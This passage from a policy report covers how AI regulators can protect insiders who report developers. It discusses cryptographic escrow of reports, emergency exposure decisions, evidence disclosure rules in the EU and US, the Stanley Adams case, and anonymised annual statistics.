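2. Her software encrypts the report and splits the key among the organisations. In a toy version with three of them, the key is 7. The software picks a random number, say 4, and gives out 7 + 4 = 11, 7 + 8 = 15 and 7 + 12 = 19. The first two organisations can subtract 11 from 15 to find the 4, and then work back to 7. Neither can do this alone.
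3. The organisations jointly scramble the name of the accused with a secret key that none of them holds alone. Two reports about the same party give the same scrambled result, so the organisations can spot a match without reading either report.
4. Each source has chosen how many matching reports there must be, including her own. If three sources choose 2, 3 and 5, nothing opens. If a fourth chooses 3, the reports with 2, 3 and 3 open together and the one with 5 stays closed.
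5. The organisations combine their shares and send the opened reports to the authority, with the sources' names.

A developer could try to find out whether a real report against it exists by having someone file a fake one. To discourage this, the system compares two reports only when they need the same number of further matches. The fake is then as likely to open as the real one, and if it opens, the authority learns who filed it. Arun and colleagues say that every escrow is vulnerable to probing, and that the ultimate defence is to make probing a crime or otherwise deter it. They also suggest filing decoy reports at random times, so that a developer with a spy in one organisation can't connect a new report with a recent argument there.

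They built a prototype and found it fast enough for normal use. Better cryptography makes waiting for a match safer, but it doesn't make a match more likely when only three people knew.

### When the danger is urgent

Sometimes the danger is too urgent to wait for a second source. If a developer is about to release a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, there is a strong case for acting even if it exposes the source. She may lose her job and perhaps her career, but the people who could die have had no say, and money can't make up for their deaths. In an emergency, the US regulators of nuclear plants and mines already put dealing with the danger ahead of protecting the source.

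However, exposing one source may deter the next. An authority that exposes a source to stop one release could then hear nothing for five years and miss several worse ones. Exposure would also wrong the source, who took a risk because an official had said he would protect her. Officials can also misjudge urgency. The report may be false, and a case handler who is short of evidence can persuade himself that a case is an emergency when it is not.

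There is little evidence on how much exposing one source deters others. CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025), an article about Psst, warns that a crackdown on one leaker could silence others, which is plausible but only a prediction. According to GIJN, whistleblowers such as the former Uber executive Mark MacGann admit that they waited many months for colleagues to step forward first, and the vast majority of Psst's new clients want to stay anonymous. One insider surveyed by AIWI wanted a channel "where you could feel certain" that using it was authorised and appropriate. These accounts suggest that potential sources care a great deal about exposure, but they don't measure how many reports an authority loses after it exposes someone.

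Failing to act can deter people too. Ayres and Unkovic cite research in which victims of harassment said they didn't report it partly because they believed "nothing can or will be done." If a source warns an authority about a disaster and it happens anyway, her colleagues may conclude that reporting is pointless.

An authority can at least work out how strong the deterrent effect would have to be to outweigh the benefit of exposing a source. Suppose it receives 40 true reports a year, and every two of them prevent one death on average. Suppose also that exposing a source now would prevent 10 deaths on average. Exposing her would do more harm than good only if the authority lost more than 20 later reports as a result, for example through a 10% drop lasting more than five years. Such a drop is possible, so deterrence is a serious argument against exposing her in this case. If exposing her would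 prevent 1,000 deaths, the argument fails, because the authority would have to lose more than 2,000 reports, or fifty years' worth.

These figures leave out the harm to the source and her colleagues, which the authority should still do what it can to reduce. It should ask the narrowest question that could stop the danger, and warn the source first if there is time. A senior official from outside the case should have to approve the decision. The authority should also publish its emergency rule and how often it has used it, so that people can consider this before they report anything.

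### A worked decision

In this invented case, an engineer reports in confidence that her company's new model could help people make biological weapons, and that the safeguard meant to prevent this has failed its test. The company plans to release the model in 18 days anyway. Five people know about the test. She objected to the release, so the authority thinks the company would suspect her first. She agrees to let the authority ask the company a broad question about safeguards. She would let it ask openly about the test only if nothing else could stop the release, and she wants two days' warning to see her lawyer.

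The authority can't count on a second source in 18 days, and the failed test may not become more widely known before the release. That leaves two realistic steps:

| Step | Time needed | Chance of getting proof | Chance that the company identifies her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every developer with a release due soon for all its safeguard tests | 11 days (7 for the answers, 4 to read them) | 60% | 10% |
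| Openly order this company to hand over the failed test | 5 days | 90% | 80% |

The authority could start with the broad request and send the open order only if that fails. The broad request might alert the company and give it time to hide evidence, so the authority lowers its estimate of the open order's chance of success from 90% to 75%. The chance of getting proof is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 90%, the same as for an open order on the first day. But the chance that the company identifies the source falls from 80% to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 80% = 38%. Both steps together take 16 days, and the authority can warn her while its staff are reading the answers. It should therefore send the broad request today.

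The choice reverses if the release is less than 16 days away. With 12 days left, for example, the authority would have time for either step, but not for one after the other. She has agreed to an open question if nothing else would work, and the broad request would fail 40% of the time, so the authority should warn her, give her the two days she asked for, and then send the open order.

If she had refused any open question, the decision would be much closer. Suppose the authority thinks her report is 70% likely to be true and that, if it is, the release carries a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths, for an average of 7 deaths. The open order is 30 percentage points more likely than the broad request to produce proof, so if proof would stop the release, the order would prevent about 2 more deaths on average. If every two later reports prevent one death on average, losing about four of them would cancel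 that gain, and a 10% drop in reports for a single year would be enough. The authority should respect her refusal and send only the broad request. If the release carried a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths, the authority would have to lose about 420 later reports to cancel the gain, so it should send the open order over her objection.

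## Using the findings in penalties, court cases and published reports

A developer facing a fine or a court case has a right to see much of the evidence against it, and may search it for clues to the source's identity as well as for a defence. How much it can learn about the source depends largely on whether the authority used the insider's report as a lead or as evidence.

### A report as a lead and as evidence

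An authority can use a report as a lead, to decide where to look, or as evidence, asking others to accept a fact because the source said so. In June 1975, French customs investigators began checking a company's imports after receiving information from an anonymous informer. According to the case text on the legal database Lexploria, they questioned the owner, seized documents, and interviewed clients, employees and an expert. The authorities then based their case on what the investigators had gathered, without asking anyone to rely on the informer's word.

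In the invented cyberattack report, the evaluation log would show that the model exceeded the developer's limit, but the developer wrote in its public safety report that the tests "found no cause for concern". Those two records could prove that the developer misreported the result. Proving that it did so on purpose is harder. The memo about outside testers would help, if the authority had obtained it through a broad request. But the manager's remark about "parking" the number was never recorded, so the authority would need someone who heard it to testify.

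Before bringing a case, the authority can delete every statement in its draft that only the source supports, then check whether the rest still proves a breach. If it does, the authority can drop the accusations that depend on the source. For example, the Commission could drop a claim of intent and still win, because Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows fines for negligent breaches as well as intentional ones, though the fine would probably be smaller.

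Keeping the source out of the case doesn't entitle the authority to hide facts that help the developer. If she also wrote that the model scored 12% after the company fixed a fault in the test, the authority should disclose that to the developer, for example by providing the log of the second run. In American criminal cases, prosecutors have to disclose important evidence that favours the defence. Officials also may not lie to a court about how an inquiry began.

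### The developer's right to see the evidence in the EU

Under the Whistleblower Directive, national authorities may disclose a source's identity in investigations and court cases only where EU or national law imposes a "necessary and proportionate obligation" to do so, for example to protect the rights of the accused. They must tell the source beforehand and explain their reasons in writing, unless the warning would jeopardise the case. The warning gives her time to see a lawyer, but the Directive doesn't let her veto the disclosure.

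A case brought by Hoffmann-La Roche, the drug company that identified Stanley Adams, did much to establish the rights of companies accused by the Commission. In *Hoffmann-La Roche v Commission* (1979), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company facing a fine must be able to comment on the alleged facts and on the documents the Commission uses against it. Under the AI Act, the Commission must likewise send a developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, which reproduces that part of the Act. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

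The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the final version of the procedure rules that the Commission had earlier published in draft. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access to the file works like this:

1. The Commission investigates, and can request documents before it opens formal proceedings. The developer can't see the file yet.
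2. The Commission sends its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, and can now ask for the file.
3. The developer receives every document that the findings mention, minus business secrets and other confidential information.
4. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the developer names in advance, receive all the documents on the file without redactions. They must not share the contents with the developer.
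5. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact a document even from these outsiders, if disclosure would harm whoever submitted it more than it would help the defence.

The unredacted access in step 4 is the main danger to a source. A technical expert who used to work with the developer's staff may recognise the writer of a report from one paragraph. Telling the developer would break the rules, but the Commission might never find out. If the expert takes a job with the developer within three years of the investigation, he must tell the Commission, but the rules don't forbid the move.

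The regulation doesn't mention whistleblowers, so it is unclear how it would treat a report from the AI Office's inbox. It excludes confidential information and the Commission's internal documents from the right of access, which might cover such a report. But it also lets the Commission disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement, and it assumes that people who voluntarily supply documents for the proceedings agree that the Commission may give others access to those documents. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's reported consent rule, and the Office should tell sources which takes precedence.

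The deadlines don't suit anonymous sources either. If the European Commission decides it may disclose information a person wanted kept confidential, that person has one week to object. A source who checks her inbox once a month could easily miss that deadline.

It would be safer to keep the original report out of the case file and build the file from records obtained on an independent ground. Whether a court would accept this probably depends on whether the report contained anything useful to the defence. The Commission can often wait until the source has left the company, because it has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

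### The informer's privilege and the SEC's exceptions

American courts usually let the government keep an informant's name secret. This informer's privilege belongs to the government, so a source can't invoke it if an agency decides to name her.

The leading case on the limits of the government's privilege to withhold an informant's identity is *Roviaro v. United States* (1957). An informant, called John Doe in the case, drove Albert Roviaro through Chicago to collect a package of heroin while a police officer hid in the boot of the car and listened. The government refused to name Doe at the trial. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction because Doe was the only other person in the deal and might have contradicted the officer or shown that Roviaro didn't know what was in the package. According to one police witness, Doe had denied knowing Roviaro.

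The court set three limits on the privilege:

- It doesn't cover the contents of a report if they wouldn't reveal who made it.
- It ends once the people who would resent the informant know who he is.
- It gives way when the informant's identity or information would help the defence, or is essential to a fair decision.

A judge has to weigh the public's interest in informants coming forward against the defendant's need to prepare a defence. If the judge orders the government to name the informant and it refuses, the judge can dismiss the case. An authority should therefore decide before suing whether it would rather lose the case or expose its source.

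Ten years later, in *McCray v. Illinois*, the same court let police withhold an informant's name when the only question was whether they had good grounds for an arrest. An engineer whose tip only led an authority to request the right logs resembles McCray's informant. An engineer who helped falsify a test result on her manager's orders is closer to John Doe, because the company could plausibly say it needs her account to defend itself.

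The SEC's secrecy rule under the Dodd-Frank Act also has exceptions. The agency can disclose identifying information once it must give that information to a defendant in a public proceeding. It can also share the information with the Justice Department and certain other regulators, including foreign ones, which are supposed to keep it confidential. The Justice Department may present it to a grand jury, or share it with potential witnesses and defendants during a criminal investigation, so a source who has dealt only with the SEC may still be exposed by another agency.

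A settlement avoids most of these problems because there is no trial and no need for witnesses. But if the developer's lawyers guess that the authority wants to protect someone, they may hold out for a lower penalty.

### The Stanley Adams case

Stanley Adams worked for Hoffmann-La Roche in Basel. On 25 February 1973 he wrote to the European commissioner for competition that the company was breaking competition law in its sale of vitamins. *The Price of Whistle blowing* (Fabri, 2012) quotes the letter: "I request you not to let my name be connected with this matter." Adams added that he would leave the company around July and would afterwards be willing to testify on oath in any court.

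The rest of the story comes mainly from the European Court of Justice's *Stenlijs Džordžs Adamss pret Eiropas Kopienu Komisiju* (1985), a Latvian translation of the judgment in Case 145/83. Adams met two Commission officials in Brussels in April 1973. That spring and summer he sent photocopies of many internal papers, including 14 notes headed "Management Information" and a letter from the chairman to the company's directors. He left the company in October and moved to Italy with his wife and children the following April.

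In October 1974 officials visited the company's subsidiaries in Paris and Brussels to obtain their own copies of the papers. The staff denied knowing anything about them. According to one official, he and his colleagues first read extracts aloud without showing the pages. When that failed, they handed over photocopies on which they had covered handwritten notes and other marks that might point to the source. The company then confirmed that the papers were genuine.

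The officials had removed the clues they could recognise in the papers, but they didn't know how Roche circulated such papers internally. Adams later accepted that the documents as a set could show which part of the company they came from. Probably only a few people had received all of them, even though each paper had gone to many. Some retellings say that Adams's name was on the papers, but the judgment doesn't describe that.

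#### The warning that Adams never received

On 8 November 1974 a Swiss lawyer named Alder visited the Commission on Roche's behalf to find out where the papers had come from. He suggested that if the Commission told him, Roche would supply the information it needed and would not seek a prosecution. Otherwise, the company would file a criminal complaint for economic espionage, and he explained the relevant article of the Swiss Criminal Code.

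The officials thought he was bluffing. On 6 December the Commission told him it would not discuss the origin of the papers, and nobody tried to warn Adams. Twelve days later, Roche filed its complaint. Alder had identified Adams as the chief suspect, mainly from the copies the officials had handed over.

Swiss police arrested Adams on New Year's Eve as he crossed the border from Italy with his family. He admitted that he was the Commission's informant. The police kept him in solitary confinement and did not let him contact his family. They also questioned his wife, who killed herself on 10 January 1975. An anonymous letter asking for help reached the Commission on 25 January. In early February, the Commission's director-general for competition confirmed to Alder by telephone that Adams was the informant.

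Adams was released on bail of 25,000 Swiss francs in March, and the Commission later reimbursed the money and paid his lawyers. In July 1976 a Basel court convicted him in his absence and gave him a one-year suspended sentence. The Commission had fined Roche 300,000 units of account a month earlier. Donnez (1980) notes in the European Parliament's *Report drawn up on behalf of the Legal Affairs Committee* that the Court of Justice later cut the fine to 200,000. He also urged the Commission to make Adams an extraordinary payment, and it gave Adams £25,000 in May 1980 (Hansard, 1984).

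#### Why the Court halved the damages

Adams sued the Commission in 1983. The Commission replied that its duty of confidentiality had ended when he left Roche, since he had offered to testify after that. The Court disagreed, reasoning that a witness in court has legal safeguards, so an offer to testify doesn't release an authority from its promise of secrecy.

The Court did not hold the Commission liable for the telephone call, because by then Adams had confessed and someone had written on his behalf to ask for help. It called the handover of the copies imprudent, since nobody had consulted Adams, but left open whether the handover alone would have made the Commission liable. The decisive failure came after Alder's visit, when the Commission knew how much danger Adams was in and should have done everything possible to warn him and ask him how to respond to the company's offer. It had no exact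 address for him, but it knew that he planned to open a meat business near Rome and made no attempt to find him.

The Commission also argued that Adams had sued after the five-year time limit. The Court rejected this argument because he had learned of Alder's visit only from the Commission's defence.

The Court nevertheless awarded Adams only half of his damages. It found that he had been negligent too, because he had not told the Commission that the papers themselves could identify him, had not asked how it would use them, and had returned to Switzerland without checking whether he was safe. Fabri calls this outrageous. He points out that Adams had no right to follow a confidential investigation and had asked only for secrecy.

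Fabri is right about the return to Switzerland, since Adams could hardly have allowed for a threat that the Commission had kept from him. The Court's point about the papers is stronger, because only Adams knew who at Roche received them. But he was not a professional investigator, and he says he never imagined that officials would take the papers outside their offices. The Commission could have asked him who had received them when two of its officials met him in April 1973.

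Adams then had to wait for the money. The Court had given the two sides nine months to agree on a sum. Hansard's *Mr Stanley Adams* records a member of the House of Lords complaining in 1986 that the nine months were over. A minister replied that the Commission wanted full documentation of the claim. The settlement is usually given as £200,000, but the evidence for that figure is poor.

#### What the Commission has changed since

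In 2017 the Commission opened an anonymous two-way mailbox for reports about cartels, and it later added tools for digital markets and AI. It could have used such a mailbox to warn Adams within a day, provided he kept checking it, and to ask him which of the papers were safe to show. The AI Office's reported consent rule now seems to require asking sources that question.

The EU courts have also given the Commission more freedom to protect informants. In a 1995 case about the plasterboard maker BPB, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could withhold letters written by customers and others against whom a dominant company might retaliate. In 2004 a lower EU court let the Commission use a document from an unnamed source as evidence in a cartel case about steel tubes. The court gave the document less weight because its origin was unclear, but accepted it where other evidence supported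 it.

Adams would still face one of the same dangers today. Economic espionage is still a crime in Switzerland, and Google and other companies do AI research in Zurich. An authority that receives a report from there should ask a Swiss lawyer what the source risks before it shows anyone a document.

### Decisions, press releases and requests for documents

A press release that thanks "a courageous insider" confirms that an insider reported the developer. The authority should therefore leave the origin of a case out of every announcement, even when the case began with a newspaper article. If it named the origin whenever that was harmless, developers would soon learn that an omitted origin meant an insider report. The SEC redacts the whistleblower's name, and usually the company's, in the award orders it publishes.

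A published decision can reveal more, because it has to give reasons. The writer of a decision about the cyberattack test could cite, by date, the evaluation log that the authority obtained from the company. But if the decision says that the authority "became aware of the result in April", the company can look up who opened the file in March. An intake officer who knows what the original report said should check the draft for such details, including in the file names and comments of the electronic version.

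Anyone, including a person acting for a developer's lawyers, can ask many public bodies for documents. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, and Dodd-Frank exempts information that could identify an SEC whistleblower from the federal public records law. The EU's rules on access to documents let the Commission refuse requests in order to protect privacy or an investigation.

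The wording of a refusal can also give a source away. If an office replies "we hold no such records" when nobody has reported a developer, and "the records are exempt" when somebody has, a developer can find out whether it has been reported by sending a request. The office should give everyone the same answer, that it neither confirms nor denies having received any reports.

### Small numbers in annual reports

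From 2027 SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the reports that covered employees have made. The report must not contain anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. The difficulty is that the law covers few companies, so even a bare number can be revealing. Suppose it covered eight, and the Attorney General published this invented table:

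| Subject of the report | Six large developers | Two small developers | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Biological weapons | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Loss of control | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 1 | 13 |

Each of the two small developers can tell from the single report in the third column that somebody has reported one of them over biological weapons. Without other information, each should put the chance that it was the one reported at 50%. If only one of them has ever tested a model for this danger, that company can be almost certain that the report is about it. SB 53 covers only staff who work on such risks, which at a small company might mean four people.

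Publishing only the last column, which combines the two groups of developers, hides the report much better. If each small developer employs 1% of all covered staff and every covered employee is equally likely to report, the chance that at least one of the four reports about biological weapons concerns a particular small developer is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%.

Leaving the cell blank would not hide the number, because anyone could subtract 3 from 4. A small developer that has hidden the result of a cyberattack test also learns from a zero that no covered employee has reported it to the Attorney General.

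Merging years helps when counts are still small after categories are combined. A total of 5 for 2027 and 2028 hides the fact that there was only one insider report in 2027, unless a later edition gives 4 for 2028 alone. Because the law requires the Attorney General to publish a report every year, the office could give the overall count annually and the breakdown by subject every three years. If it received only one or two insider reports in a year, it could write "fewer than ten", and it should use the same words in a year with none. The US agency that runs Medicare has a similar threshold and does not publish counts of one to ten patients.

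Vaguer figures make it harder for the public to see whether the office acts on the reports it receives. The office can still publish its typical reply time, which reveals little about any one company.

### What the authority owes the source afterwards

The source should hear the outcome from the authority before she reads about it in the news. An official may not be able to tell her everything, particularly if the news could move a share price, but he can usually tell her that an announcement will come that week. She can then decide whether to be at work that day and prepare how she will react. His message should not describe evidence she hasn't seen, because if she repeats it to a colleague, the company may trace it to her.

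Retaliation may begin only after the decision is published, because the developer may not have suspected a report until then. This is perhaps two years after the source wrote to the authority, and California's 90-day presumption of retaliation would probably have expired long before. The intake officer should therefore contact the source on fixed dates, such as one, three, six and twelve months after publication, and ask about pay, share awards and project assignments as well as dismissal.

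The authority can also watch for retaliation without singling anyone out. A settlement could require the developer to report every dismissal, demotion and unusual pay decision in its safety department for two years. This would also reveal whether the company had punished someone it mistook for the source. The authority should include this condition in every settlement with a developer so that its presence doesn't suggest a source exists.

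The judgment in the Adams case shows that if the authority exposes a source, it should tell her at once what it disclosed, to whom and when, and let her decide how to respond to any offer or threat from the company. EU institutions must also report a personal data breach to the data protection supervisor within 72 hours if it is likely to put someone at risk. If the risk is high, they must also tell the person affected without undue delay.

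The authority can then help her by giving her a signed statement that she made the report, which she can use in a retaliation claim, and by paying for a lawyer she chooses. It should also compensate her without making her sue. Adams was still waiting for his damages almost twelve years after the officials handed over the copies.

A source in the United States may find it harder to get compensation from the agency that exposed her. The federal Privacy Act lets people sue over unlawful disclosure of their personal records, but they normally have to show that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully, so a careless mistake like the one with Adams's papers might not be enough. The Act also generally protects only citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out many AI researchers on work visas. An authority could set aside money to compensate exposed sources before it receives its first report,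 and publish the terms on which it will pay.
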